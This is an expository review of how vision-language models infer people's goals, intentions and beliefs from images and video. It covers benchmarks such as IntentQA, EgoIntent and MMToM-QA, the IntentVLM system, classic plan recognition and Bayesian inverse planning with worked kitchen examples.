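# Inferring other agents' intentions with vision-language models, and how far cooperation can rely on it

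## What it means to infer an intention from what can be seen

Inferring an agent's intention means working out, from what it does, what it is trying to bring about and how it plans to do so. The agent may be a person, a robot or a piece of software. People do this constantly without noticing, and rely on it when they share a workspace. Researchers now use vision-language models (VLMs) for this task, which take images or video together with text and answer in text. They hope that a machine with this ability could help people without waiting for instructions and work alongside other machines without exchanging messages. Whether it can depends first on what exactly the model infers, because "intention" covers several things, and a model can easily get one right and another wrong.

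### Action, goal, intention and belief

Suppose a household robot watches a woman take a mug from a shelf and walk towards a counter with a kettle and a coffee machine on it. The robot is the observer, the agent that watches and makes the inference. The woman is its partner, because the robot has to act alongside her. We can ask the robot's model at least four things about her: what she is doing, what she will do next, what her goal is, and what her intention is. She is carrying a mug to the counter. Next, she may set it under the machine's spout. Her goal, the state of the world she wants to bring about, may be a cup of coffee on the table. Her intention, the course of action she has committed to, may be to brew that coffee with the machine, now, in this mug.

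The distinction between a goal and an intention comes from the philosophy of action. Bratman (1987) treated intentions as elements of partial plans. The psychologists Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues (2005) adapted the idea to suit an observer in *Understanding and sharing intentions*. They defined a goal as "that X be the case" and an intention as "to do A" in pursuit of that goal.

A model can get any one of the four right and another wrong. It may describe the current action correctly but expect the woman to fill the kettle when she is heading for the coffee machine. It may correctly predict that she will put the mug down on the counter, but she would do that whatever she planned to drink, so the correct prediction is no evidence about her goal. It may identify her goal as coffee but miss her intention, which is to boil the kettle and pour the water over ground beans. A robot that then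 switches on the coffee machine has chosen the wrong appliance. Or the model may identify her intention but predict the wrong next action, because she goes to the fridge for milk first.

All of this depends on what she believes about the kitchen. If she thinks the machine's water tank is full when it is empty, she will press the button, while a model that reasons from the tank's real state will predict that she goes to the tap. Theory of mind means attributing beliefs, goals and intentions to others and using them to explain or predict behaviour. Its classic test uses a false belief like this one.

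Goals can also serve other goals. She wants the coffee for some reason, such as to wake up or to welcome a guest, and Tomasello and colleagues point out that the goal of a lower-level action is also a means to a higher-level goal. A test therefore has to specify which level it covers. *EgoIntent* (Pan, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of first-person video, has separate questions about the immediate goal of a step, the role of that step in the larger procedure, and the next action. For one kitchen clip, the three answers are grasping a noodle packet, making instant noodles, and picking the packet up.

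Sometimes the action is itself part of the goal. Tomasello and colleagues describe a child who approaches a closed box with new scissors. If someone opens the box before the child arrives, a child who wanted it open will be happy, but one who wanted to cut it open will not. Similarly, a robot that hands the woman a finished coffee will please her if she just wanted the coffee, but not if she wanted to make it herself, and the robot can't tell which from her walk to the counter.

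How much of this a robot needs depends on its job. Predicting her next action is enough to keep out of her way, but to fetch the milk, the robot needs something like her goal. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, holds that a machine should also be able to explain why people act as they do, which methods that only extrapolate a trajectory cannot do. Engineers often require less. *IntentVLM* (Rahimi, Grislain and colleagues, 2026) treats goal and intention as interchangeable, on the assumption that the person neither deceives anyone nor pursues something unattainable. This is a reasonable simplification, but goal and intention can still differ under that assumption, because a woman who wants coffee can make it in two ways.

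### What the model receives, and what it cannot see

A typical VLM uses an image encoder to turn video frames into strings of numbers that a language model can process alongside the words of a question. The language model then writes its answer piece by piece. In the opening example of the IntentVLM paper, a camera records someone in a kitchen, and the model outputs phrases such as "Make coffee" and "Heat water for tea". The visual input is often limited. Pan and colleagues, for example, gave each model 16 frames per clip in their controlled experiments.

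Some systems give the model more input. *HINT-Plan* (Liu, Palmieri and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.6-Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, a sequence of images from a fixed camera, a scene graph (a map of the rooms and objects and how they relate), and the robot's own instructions. The model returned a description of what the person had done, some reasoning about what might happen next, a predicted goal, the relevant objects, and the goals of both person and robot rewritten as logical statements for a planning program. The model composed all of this text, and the person's goal in it is still a hypothesis, even when written in precise notation.

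The observer forms the hypothesis from only part of the scene and part of the partner's history. In the kitchen, the side of the mug may hide a tea bag, and the woman may have filled the kettle ten minutes earlier, before the robot came in. The robot's camera also does not show what she sees from where she stands. The machine may hide an unplugged cable from her that the robot can see clearly. In HINT-Plan, Liu and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by assuming that both the robot and the human know everything on the map.

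Seeing more of an episode helps an observer infer its goal. *Neuro-Symbolic Hierarchical Intention Anticipation in Human Behavior* (2026) tested a purpose-built predictor that combines a neural network with symbolic rules. The predictor named the overall goal correctly 67.2% of the time after a quarter of the episode and 81.4% after three quarters. But the next action was often easy to guess early on, because it still belonged to the activity already under way, so an observer can be most accurate about the next step when it knows least about the overall goal.

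A wrong guess about another agent's intention matters more when agents are cooperating. The standard model of cooperation is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. It has n agents, and at each moment the world is in some state s. Agent i does not see s, but receives its own observation oᵢ and chooses an action aᵢ based on its observations so far. The actions of all the agents together change the state, and every agent receives the same reward r(s, a₁, …, aₙ). *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) builds on this with a fuller model in which each agent also has a memory.

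The reward for the robot and the woman might be high when coffee reaches the table and low when they collide or reach for the same tap. The robot's best action, a₁, depends on the woman's action, a₂, which depends on what she has seen and what she plans, and the robot has access to neither. Even if both want the coffee on the table and so share a reward, the robot still has to work out which part of the job she has taken on. With a real person, the robot may not even know the reward, since only that person knows which drink they want.

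### Why the evidence leaves several answers open

Even a perfect view of the scene would not settle what someone intends. Tomasello and colleagues point out that the same movement of an object towards another person can be giving, lending, returning, selling or getting rid of it. A language model working from text alone had the same problem in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026). Given a single move in a block-stacking puzzle, block O onto block R, it assigned every candidate goal the same likelihood, because the move could be a step towards many arrangements. It identified the right goal after a longer sequence with a clear stacking pattern.

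Next actions are also hard to predict in natural video. Pan and colleagues showed three people 320 short steps from everyday activities, each cut off just before its outcome. The participants found several next actions reasonable in 32.8% of the cases and judged another 29.1% not reliably predictable from what they had seen. That leaves fewer than four in ten with one answer that an attentive human would expect. The participants found the immediate goal much easier to infer, and thought they could identify it in 91.6% of the steps. A model that fails to predict the recorded next action may therefore still have made a sensible guess.

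The observer cannot count on competent behaviour either. An action may fail, or it may cause something the agent never meant. If the woman presses the hot-water button by mistake, the robot still sees her produce a cup of hot water. A camera also cannot detect an intention that the agent has not begun to act on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) calls this "pure intending", as when someone intends to write a book review but has yet to open the book. And some agents hide their aims. Rahimi and colleagues note that a person may have a self-serving reason for doing something that looks helpful.

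Knowledge from outside the clip, such as what people usually do with mugs at eight in the morning or what this woman drank yesterday, narrows down her possible intentions. A system can infer her intention formally, by working out which goals would make the observed actions a sensible plan, or rely on whatever a model learned in training. Either way, the answer depends partly on prior expectation, so it will tend to be wrong when she wants something other than her usual drink, such as tea.

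### Where the "true" intention comes from

Researchers can't look up a person's intention to check an inference against it, so the simplest solution is to write the intention in advance. HINT-Plan does this in VirtualHome, a simulator of household activities, where a scripted human follows a known goal. In the "make coffee" script, the human switches on the coffee maker, and the correct answer is that the coffee should go to the kitchen table and the human should sit down to drink it. GPT-5.6-Sol, at its lowest reasoning setting, recovered the full scripted goal in about 64% of 2,400 trials over six activities. A guess counted as correct if it contained every scripted goal, even if it also contained others. A second measure penalised the extras.

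Scripts give clear labels, but scripted people behave more consistently than real people usually do. Liu and colleagues assume a cooperative human who sticks to the goal, and their planning program generates the rest of the human's actions jointly with the robot's. Such a test therefore doesn't include people who change their minds partway through. The script can also contain information that the images don't. In the "clean table" activity, the model sees the human carry one piece of tableware to the sink and has to infer that a second will follow, although a human who meant to move only one would have looked the same.

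In *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents*, Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues (2025) had 348 participants act out 165 scripted scenarios while wearing recording devices, producing 3,477 clips, each labelled with a goal. According to *Embodied AI Agents* (2025), people chose the right goal from a list 93% of the time, and the best VLM at the time did so 84% of the time. Whether people's errors came from the viewers, the actors or the script, it would be unreasonable to demand a score of 100% on such a test.

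Researchers usually rely on human annotators to label intentions in unscripted video. For EgoIntent, annotators wrote down the immediate goal and its role from the footage, and used what happened afterwards to record the next action. An independent audit of 756 steps found 95.8% free of faults. Of the 32 faulty steps, 29 gave a next action that was not the immediate continuation, and 23 let the viewer see the outcome too early. Even this careful work shows only that several viewers interpreted the scene the same way, and the person wearing the camera might have given a different answer.

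Intentions can also be labelled from later behaviour. *EgoToM* (Li, Veerabadran and colleagues, 2025) used narrated first-person videos. It gave GPT-4-Turbo the narration of what the camera wearer went on to do, and the model wrote the "true" goal, belief and next actions for an earlier moment. The label is therefore based on something that happened, but the method fails when later actions don't reflect the earlier intention. If the camera wearer sets out to make coffee, finds no beans and makes tea, the later behaviour suggests that the goal was tea. Labels for beliefs are the least reliable, because many different beliefs can lead to the same actions, and here a language model chose among them.

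The design of the questions also affects the scores. People in the EgoToM study got close to 90% on goals, 70% on beliefs and 77% on next actions. The models, which date from 2024 or early 2025 and worked from either video frames or written narration, mostly passed 80% on goals with enough context but reached only a little over 50% on beliefs and next actions. Guessing would give 33% on goals and 25% on the other two. But the wrong answers about beliefs and actions all had to fit the true goal, while the wrong goals only had to be plausible, and this explains some of the gap between goals and beliefs. Researchers can at least score next-action predictions without making any claim about a mind.

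### Plan recognition before vision-language models

Researchers studied how to infer intentions from actions decades before vision-language models existed. Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson (1978), in *The plan recognition problem*, presented BELIEVER, a psychological theory of how people infer an actor's goal and organise the observed actions into a plan. Kautz (1991) described plan recognition as the inverse of plan synthesis, and observed that nearly all work on it had dealt with specific domains, such as understanding stories. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, treated this inverse problem probabilistically. They assumed that agents tend to act rationally towards their goals, and used this assumption to infer goals from actions. They developed the idea further in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009), and Ullman, Baker and colleagues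 (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, extended it to social goals, such as helping another agent up a hill or blocking its way.

In all of that work, researchers built the inference in by hand. Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, asked whether agents that learn only from reward can develop it on their own. Three simulated agents had to cover three landmarks on a plane without colliding. The shared reward was in effect r = −Σₖ minⱼ d(k, j) − c, where d(k, j) is the distance from landmark k to agent j and c is the number of collisions. (The formula in the paper lacks the first minus sign, without which the agents would be rewarded for staying away from the landmarks.) Each agent received no images, only 14 numbers giving its own velocity and position and the relative positions of the landmarks and the other two agents.

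After training, the researchers fitted a linear classifier to the activity inside each agent's neural network to predict which landmark each teammate would end up covering. Using the first hidden layer, the classifier was right 50–70% of the time, against 33% for chance. It was less accurate on the raw observations, so the network had turned the positions into something closer to "who is going where". The label was again later behaviour, the landmark an agent finally reached. The classifier beat chance even at the first time step, before there was any behaviour to observe, so part of what the network encoded must have come from the layout, perhaps from which landmark each agent was nearest to. The classifier's success also doesn't show that the agent used the information.

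The same study found that agents could also coordinate by relying on their partners' habits. Under the standard training method, the agents developed favourite landmarks. In one run, the third agent covered the third landmark in 99% of the episodes where the team succeeded, so its target could be predicted without observing it. Matiisen and colleagues then paired that agent with two partners that always went straight to fixed spots. When its favourite landmark was the free one, the team covered all three in 78% of episodes. When one of the other two was free, the team did so in only 5% or 2% of episodes, depending on the landmark. Shuffling the order in which the agents appeared in each other's observations during training prevented them from relying on a partner's habits, and those agents did about equally well with familiar and unfamiliar partners. The 50–70% figure comes from agents trained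 this way, so favourite landmarks do not explain it.

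## Reading a goal directly from images and video

The simplest way to infer someone's goal with a VLM is to show it some frames and ask what the person is trying to do. Designers of earlier plan-recognition systems had to list the possible goals in advance and describe how a sensible person would pursue them. A VLM relies instead on what it learned in training about things like kitchens, mugs and people.

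### From video to a named goal

To infer the goal of the woman in the kitchen, the robot's software first picks some frames from its video, usually at equal intervals. It gives these to the model with a question, such as "What is she trying to do?", and any helpful context, such as the time of day. The model then writes a goal as free text or picks one from a list.

Each step can lose information. The frames omit what happens between them, the image encoder may blur a small detail such as the position of a switch, and a question about the mug may produce an answer about the mug when the robot needs to know about the coffee. Context can also lose detail before it reaches the model. In *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents*, the models received a summary of the wearer's earlier recordings. Two other VLMs captioned those recordings, and the summary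 kept only the events that appeared in both captions.

Models do much better when they can choose the goal from a list. The best VLM scored 84% on this benchmark when picking one of four options. When GPT-4.1 and open models from 2024 and 2025 had to write the goal themselves, they produced a relevant one only 55% of the time. A list rules out almost everything a person might want, and a robot in a real kitchen has no such list.

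### Cues that fall between the frames

Suppose the robot's video lasts 30 seconds and the software takes 16 frames, or about one every 1.9 seconds. If the woman touches the switch on the coffee machine for half a second, the chance that at least one frame shows it is roughly one in four. The model may then receive only pictures of a woman standing at a counter. *Shot-Aware Frame Sampling for Video Understanding* (2026) notes that even strong VLMs cannot reliably infer a missed event from the frames around it.

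Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Moment-Video*, measured the problem with 1,000 questions about brief events. Of the 609 events they timed, 87.7% lasted a second or less. At one frame per second, Gemini-3.1-Pro answered 26.9% of the questions correctly and GPT-5.4 answered 20.4%. The best of the 34 models, Seed-2.0-Pro, reached 39.6%, against 84.3% for people. The scoring was strict, since a multiple-choice answer counted only if the model chose it under every ordering of the options. The questions cover only what happened, and inferring an intention from that is a further step.

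Raising the frame rate to five frames per second improved Gemini-3.1-Pro's score to 38.3%, but raising it to 16 brought no further gain. At eight frames per second, human reviewers judged that the frames given to the open models contained enough evidence to answer at least 278 of 300 sampled questions. The models answered only 21–32% of those correctly, so some of their errors must arise after the frames are sampled.

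Gu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning*, tested this more directly. They took 200 questions about real-world videos and paired each with a simpler question, using the same 16 frames, about something the model had to recognise to answer the original, such as an object or an action. Six of the seven models scored 70.5–86.0% on the simpler questions, 32.5–50.5 percentage points higher than on the originals. The smallest model did about equally badly on both.

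On the full set of 8,000 questions, the best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, scored 57.3% overall and 69.5% on questions about actions and intentions. People averaged 90.6% overall. The models date from 2025, and Gemini-2.5-Pro also helped filter the questions, which may have favoured it.

### IntentVLM: propose some goals, then choose one

IntentVLM, the system that Rahimi and colleagues built, splits the inference into two stages. Let V be the video and Q a question about the person's intention. The first model, with trained parameters φ, proposes a set of candidate goals:

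𝒢 = F(V, Q; φ) = {G₁, …, G_K}

The system keeps the top five. A second model, with parameters θ, gives each of them a probability, and the system takes the most probable one as the intention I:

I = argmax over Gₖ in 𝒢 of P(Gₖ | V, Q, 𝒢; θ)

The second model estimates how likely each goal is, given the video, the question and the other candidates. For the woman with the mug, the candidates might be making coffee, making tea, washing the mug, putting it away and serving a guest. If she wants to water a plant with it, the second model can't identify that goal because it isn't on the list. A high probability means only that the model rates a goal as more likely than the other four.

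Treating the goal that the formula selects as the person's intention requires assuming that the person is neither deceptive nor pursuing an unattainable goal. This assumption excludes some ordinary cases, such as a woman who sets out to make coffee without knowing that there are no beans. A helpful robot should notice that she can't succeed.

Both models are versions of Qwen3-VL, an open-weight VLM. The one that proposes goals has 8 billion parameters, and the one that chooses has 2 or 4 billion. Rahimi and colleagues froze the original weights and trained a small set of extra weights for each model, a method called low-rank adaptation. The training data came from a dataset that *IntentQA* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2023) introduced. Each example has a video, a question and five possible answers, one of them correct. The questions cover why someone does something, how they carry out an intention,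 and what they did before or after.

The second model learned to pick the correct answer, while the first learned to reproduce all five options, four of which are wrong. The first model therefore learned to write plausible quiz options, which may differ from the goals a person in the scene might really have.

The table compares accuracy on IntentQA when the system chooses from the five supplied answers.

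| System | Trained on IntentQA? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | No | 20% |
| GPT, text only | No | 51.55% |
| Li and colleagues' model (2023) | Yes | 57.64% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No | 68.8% |
| LVNet | No | 71.7% |
| People | No | 78.49% |
| IntentVLM, second stage | Yes | 85.15% |

Rahimi and colleagues compared IntentVLM with the 2023 baselines, which it beat by more than 27 points. *ENTER* (2025) reports scores for Gemini 1.5 Flash and LVNet that reduce this lead to about 13 points over a system with no training on this dataset. IntentVLM also beat people on the test set, but it was trained on questions from the same source and may have learned how correct options are usually worded. It scored 79.93% on the validation set.

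The 85.15% also doesn't measure the first stage, because the dataset supplied the candidates. When the system had to produce its own, it did slightly worse than the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL with no extra training. On the test set, it scored 19.18 for word overlap with the reference answer, against 19.75 for Qwen3-VL without that training, and 34.67 against 41.04 for similarity of meaning. It was ahead on word overlap only in the validation set, by 21.05 to 19.71. The paper reports that the two-stage method gained about 5 points over a model fine-tuned to answer directly, but the fine-tuning had made that model worse. Word overlap is also a crude measure here, since "make coffee" and "prepare a hot drink" share no words. Still, these results don't support the claim that proposing goals first helps when nobody supplies a list.

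The second benchmark, Inst-IT Bench, tests whether a model can follow particular people and objects in images and videos. It has 1,036 questions about 338 images and 1,001 about 206 videos. Rahimi and colleagues used it to check whether training on intentions had damaged the model's general understanding of scenes. The trained model scored very close to the untrained one and was competitive with models about twice its size. The benchmark doesn't test intention recognition, and the comparison with people covers only IntentQA.

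### Right answers from wrong cues

A model can also name the right intention while misreading the picture. Wen, Mainali and Sen (2025), in *How Well Can Vision-Language Models Understand Humans' Intention?*, showed four models 30 photographs and asked what each person intended or felt, which visual cues supported that answer, and what might happen next. The researchers compared the models' free-form answers with their own annotations and gave half marks for partly correct ones.

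| Model | Intention (of 30) | Visual cues (of 30) | What happens next (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 27 | 28 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.5 | 27 | 27.5 |
| DeepSeek (7B) | 17 | 16.5 | 16 |
| LLaVA (7B) | 7.5 | 8.5 | 7 |

The totals for intentions and cues are close, but the models sometimes got one right and the other wrong in the same image. GPT-4o-mini mistook a purse for a camera and still got the overall intention right. DeepSeek failed to recognise firefighters and police officers from their uniforms but inferred what they were doing. In other images the wrong cue did matter, as when DeepSeek placed a police interrogation in a hospital.

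None of the four models recognised that someone was cheating in an exam. They described the person as "focused" or "multitasking". Someone who cheats usually tries to look as if they are working, so IntentVLM's assumption about deception would exclude this case.

Thirty images are too few to estimate how often any of this happens, and the researchers left out pictures with ambiguous cues. The test also can't establish which cue produced an answer. A model writes its explanation the same way it writes the rest of its text, and the explanation may be wrong even if the answer came from the right part of the image. A better test would be to change the picture and check whether the answer changes.

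*VAGUE*, a larger benchmark by Nam, Ahn and colleagues, partly does this by varying how much of the scene the model receives. It pairs each of 1,677 images with an indirect request. Most of the images come from films and online clips, and the rest come from first-person video. In one example, a speaker asks someone in a dimly lit dining room whether they forgot to pay the electricity bill. The speaker wants them to adjust the lamp. The wrong options are to check the bill for errors, which takes the words literally; to open curtains that aren't in the room; and to check a candle, which belongs to a different scene.

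On the film and online images, GPT-4o chose correctly 46.4% of the time from the words alone, 69.5% with a short caption and 65.1% with the image itself. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the figures were 29.6%, 55.6% and 74.2%. On a sample of 400 questions, people scored 94% and the best model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, scored 72.3%. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025.

Nam and colleagues conclude that models perceive the scene but fail to use it to work out what the speaker means, but the models' errors only partly support this. Qwen2.5-VL-72B made 111 mistakes on the 400 questions and chose the literal reading in 60 of them, which fits the conclusion. However, when GPT-4o was given the images, it chose an option that didn't match the scene more often (367 times) than the literal reading (226 times). It also did better with captions than with images, so some of its difficulty was in reading the images.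 Prompting GPT-4o to reason step by step about the image improved its accuracy by only 1.8 points.

### Inferring a goal from what changed

A robot can also ignore most of a person's movements and look at what they changed. *Proactive Robot Assistance via Event-Driven Reasoning over State Changes* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that works this way at a table. A depth camera tracks the height of everything on the surface. When the heights start to change, the system saves the last stable picture, and it takes another when the table has settled again. A VLM receives both pictures, with the objects numbered in the second, but no description of the task. It infers what the person is doing and returns instructions to pick up an object, place it somewhere or wait. The robot's own software works out the coordinates.

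The researchers used Qwen3.5-122B, a 2026 open-weight model, with no extra training. In 60 trials, a person added a block to an unfinished sum and the robot had to complete it. In another 30, the person sorted three of four items onto a fruit mat and a vegetable mat, and the robot had to place the last one. In the final 30, the person put down a peeler, and the robot had to move the potato to the cutting board. The robot responded appropriately in 95.0% of the 120 trials, including 7.5% in which it first asked the person to choose between objects. It made no errors with the sums or the peeler but failed in 20% of the sorting trials, often by putting the right item in the wrong place.

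Waiting for the change to finish was essential. When the system consulted the VLM every two seconds instead, appropriate responses fell to 27.5%, because the pictures often showed an action halfway through and the plan was out of date by the time the robot moved. The "before" picture mattered less. Without it, the robot still responded appropriately in 84.2% of trials, although it waited unnecessarily 14 times instead of twice.

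Each of these tasks had one correct response, which is often not the case in a real kitchen. The team also ran 60 trials in which the robot could do nothing useful, for example because no remaining block would complete the sum. The robot correctly waited in 76.7% of them. Adding an explicit instruction stating the task made it more likely to act when it shouldn't, and it waited in only 50.0%. *Event-Driven Proactive Assistive Manipulation with Grounded Vision-Language Planning* (Liu, Su et al., 2026) describes an earlier version of the system, in which the robot waited in 12 of 20 such trials. Most of the failures occurred when the model assumed some other aim, such as tidying the blocks.

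Two pictures can't show how a change came about. If the woman puts her mug beside the kettle, the robot can't tell from them whether she chose the spot or just needed a free hand. *The Low Frequency Trap* (2026) found a similar trade-off when it replaced evenly spaced frames with frames centred on the events. The share of exactly correct counts of a ball's bounces rose from 19.5% to as much as 68.6%. But in a task that required tracking successive states, the frames between events contained history that the model needed.

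### What a correct label shows

Anyone who sees "2 + 3 =" next to a spare 5 can tell which block comes next without thinking about the person who laid out the others. In the sums task, the robot responded appropriately in 93.3% of trials from the "after" picture alone. Similarly, a mug beside a coffee machine at eight in the morning suggests coffee, whoever is holding it. A model that answers "make coffee" may have followed the woman's actions or recognised a familiar scene. Researchers have to change one source of information at a time to tell which.

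A first check is to remove the video. A text-only GPT got 51.55% on IntentQA, far above chance, so many answers can be guessed from the wording of the questions and options. In *Commonsense Video Question Answering through Video-Grounded Entailment Tree Reasoning* (2025), volunteers correctly answered 79.3% of questions from another video benchmark without watching the videos. After the researchers rewrote the options to be equally plausible, that fell to 44.6%, while volunteers who watched the videos still got 93.9%. Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in a later paper also called *IntentQA*, acknowledge that ordinary accuracy may overestimate what models can do on their dataset.

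The next control keeps the scene and removes the action. In Moment-Video, Liu and colleagues deleted the frames that showed the decisive event. The accuracy of Qwen3.6-27B fell from 30.7% to 15.7%, so the model kept about half its score without the evidence that was supposed to determine the answer. An equivalent test for intentions would mask the woman and leave the kitchen. If the model still answered "make coffee", that would show it can produce the answer from the kitchen alone.

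Matched pairs are a stricter test, because the same scene then has two correct answers. One clip shows the woman heading for the coffee machine and the other shows her heading for the kettle, with everything else the same, and the model gets credit only if it names both goals correctly. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) shows that this kind of scoring can reveal differences that average accuracy misses, though its pairs tested questions about speed. Two versions of a model both averaged 92.1% on ordinary test questions, but one got both halves of a pair right 96.7% of the time and the other only 84.4%. IntentQA includes videos in which people perform the same action for different reasons, such as pointing to guide a child's attention or pointing to ask for a drink. But these videos also differ in setting, so a model can use the setting to guess the reason.

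The question and the options have to stay the same across a pair, so that only the image differs. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) instead kept the photograph the same and paired it with a harmless request and a harmful one. A classifier trained on a VLM's internal activity separated the two kinds of request about as well when a plain grey image replaced the photograph, so success on those pairs did not show that the model had used the scene.

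It also helps to include pairs in which the usual answer is wrong. For example, a woman might carry her mug to the coffee machine and use it to refill the water tank. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) similarly altered images and found that models often gave the answer that would normally be true. Showing the models the original image for comparison did not reliably correct this.

Even a model that passes all these tests might just name whichever appliance the woman is closest to. A stricter pair of clips would keep her movements identical and change the obstacles. Suppose she walks in a curve that takes her near the kettle, and both clips stop before she reaches anything. The curve is a sensible route to the coffee machine if a chair blocks the direct one, but without the chair, the kettle is the more likely goal. A model that changes its answer accordingly has probably taken into account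 that people tend to choose efficient routes, which is the assumption behind inverse planning.

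## Inverse planning: finding the goal that explains the actions

Inverse planning calculates which goals could explain a person's actions, assuming that people choose efficient routes to their goals. Most actions make sense for several goals, so the result is a probability for each possible goal.

### Weighing goals with Bayes' theorem

The robot needs to know how likely each goal is, given what the woman has done. That is hard to judge directly, but the reverse is easier: if she wanted coffee, how likely would she be to walk to that cupboard? Bayes' theorem converts one into the other. It needs a prior, P(g), which is how likely goal g was before she did anything. It also needs a likelihood, P(aₜ | g, bₜ), which is the probability that someone with goal g and belief bₜ would take action aₜ at step t. If each action depends only on her goal, her belief and the state of the kitchen at that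 moment, the likelihoods multiply:

P(g | a₁, …, a_T) = P(g) × P(a₁ | g, b₁) × … × P(a_T | g, b_T) / Z

Z is the sum of the same product over every goal the robot considers, and dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The result is the posterior, the probability of each goal given the observed actions.

Suppose the ground coffee is in the left cupboard and the tea is in the right one, and the woman knows this. The robot considers three goals she might have: coffee, tea or water. She takes a mug from the shelf, walks to the left cupboard and opens it. The numbers below are invented but reasonable.

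| | Coffee | Tea | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Likelihood of taking a mug | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Likelihood of walking to the left cupboard | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Likelihood of opening it | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Product | 0.252 | 0.016 | 0.001 |
| Posterior | 94% | 6% | under 1% |

The mug is weak evidence of the goal, because people use one for both coffee and tea. After that action, the probability of coffee is 54% and that of tea is 43%. The walk to the left cupboard is much stronger evidence and raises coffee to 89%. The update depends only on how likely an action is under each goal relative to the others, so an action that is equally likely under every goal changes nothing, however unusual it is.

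Now suppose a flatmate swapped the coffee and the tea last night without the woman knowing, so she still thinks the tea is in the left cupboard. The kitchen and her movements are as before, but walking left now has a likelihood of 0.1 if she wants coffee and 0.7 if she wants tea. For opening the cupboard, the likelihoods are 0.5 for coffee and 0.9 for tea. The products become 0.020 for coffee, 0.202 for tea and 0.001 for water, so coffee falls from 94% to 9% and tea rises to 91%. A robot that assumed she knew where everything was would prepare the wrong drink.

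The robot usually can't be sure what she believes, so it has to add up the products for each possible belief, weighted by how likely that belief is. If there is an 80% chance that she knows about the swap, coffee has a probability of 79% and tea 20%.

The robot can use the same numbers to infer what she believes. If she has already said she wants coffee, the chance that she is unaware of the swap drops from 20% to 2%, because someone who wanted coffee and thought it was on the right would probably have gone right. If the robot doesn't know her goal, the chance drops only to 17%. Actions depend on both goals and beliefs, so knowing one makes the other much easier to infer.

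Her belief also changes as she looks around. When she opens the left cupboard, she sees the coffee, whatever she expected to find. Suppose she then closes it without taking anything. Someone who wants coffee would rarely do that (say 0.05), but someone who wants tea usually would (0.9), and someone who wants water might (0.5). The probability that she wants tea then rises from 20% to 82%.

### Where the likelihoods come from

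In the classic version of inverse planning, a planning program supplies the likelihoods. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum's 2009 model assumed that people usually choose good actions but sometimes choose worse ones. The standard formula for this is:

P(a | g, b) = exp(β Q(a; g, b)) / Σₐ′ exp(β Q(a′; g, b))

Q measures how well things should turn out for someone with goal g and belief b who takes action a and then carries on sensibly. It includes the effort of reaching the goal, such as a detour around a chair. The number β sets how reliably the person picks the best action. At zero she acts at random, and at very high values she almost always picks it. If she wants coffee and is seven times as likely to go left as right, β times the difference in Q between going left and going right is about 1.95, the natural logarithm of 7.

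To calculate Q, the program has to solve a planning problem at every step for every combination of goal and belief. This is manageable in a small grid but slow in a simulated flat with dozens of objects. In *MMToM-QA*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2024) replaced the planner with a language model. They called their method BIP-ALM (Bayesian Inverse Planning Accelerated by Language Models).

BIP-ALM first converts its inputs into symbols. A vision program turns each video frame into a three-dimensional map and then into a graph of objects and their relations. GPT-4 parses any accompanying text into statements such as In(apple, fridge) and actions such as "walk towards kitchen". The system merges the graphs and the parsed text into one sequence of states and actions. It also turns each possible answer to a question into a hypothesis that pairs a goal with a belief.

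The method then compares two hypotheses, (g₁, b₁) and (g₂, b₂), by the ratio of their probabilities. Each hypothesis gets a score with three factors:

score(g, b) = π(aₜ | g, b) × P(b | b̂ₜ₋₁, sₜ) × Π π(a_τ | g, b̂_τ), for all steps τ before t

Here π is the likelihood of an action, sₜ is the current state and b̂ is the system's estimate of what the person believed earlier. The score is therefore high if the latest action fits the hypothesized goal and belief, the person could plausibly have come to hold that belief, and the earlier actions also fit the goal.

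The language model supplies π. The system gives it a description of the state, a goal and a belief, then reads the probability the model assigns to the words for the action the person took. The system does not ask the model what the person wants. Jin and colleagues used two small open models, GPT-J with 6 billion parameters and LLaMA 2 with 7 billion, and fine-tuned them on simulated household behaviour.

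### MMToM-QA: one person looking for something

To test the method, Jin and colleagues made 134 videos, averaging 36 actions each, of a simulated person searching a flat for everyday objects. They paired the videos with 600 questions, half about goals and half about beliefs. Most systems received both the video and a written description of the flat and the person's actions. In one example, Emily walks past a wine glass on the kitchen table and heads for the cabinets and the microwave, which contains a cupcake. She is more likely to want the cupcake than the wine glass, because someone who wanted the glass would have taken it.

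A belief question is about what a person thinks, given an assumed goal. For example, if Elizabeth has been trying to get a bottle of wine and is about to open the fridge, does she think there is one inside? Answering this takes the same kind of inference that lowered the woman's chance of being unaware of the swap from 20% to 2%.

Each question has two options, so guessing would give 50%. People scored 93.0% with video and text, 82.5% with text alone and 68.9% with video alone. GPT-4V, a 2023 model, scored 44.0% with both. It did worse than guessing because it made the same mistakes repeatedly, such as treating a person's false belief as true. It also got only 4% right on questions in which someone opens a container and closes it without taking anything. Jin and colleagues suspect that GPT-4V assumed the goal had to be one of the objects inside. In the woman's case, it would conclude that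 she wants coffee just after she has left it in the cupboard.

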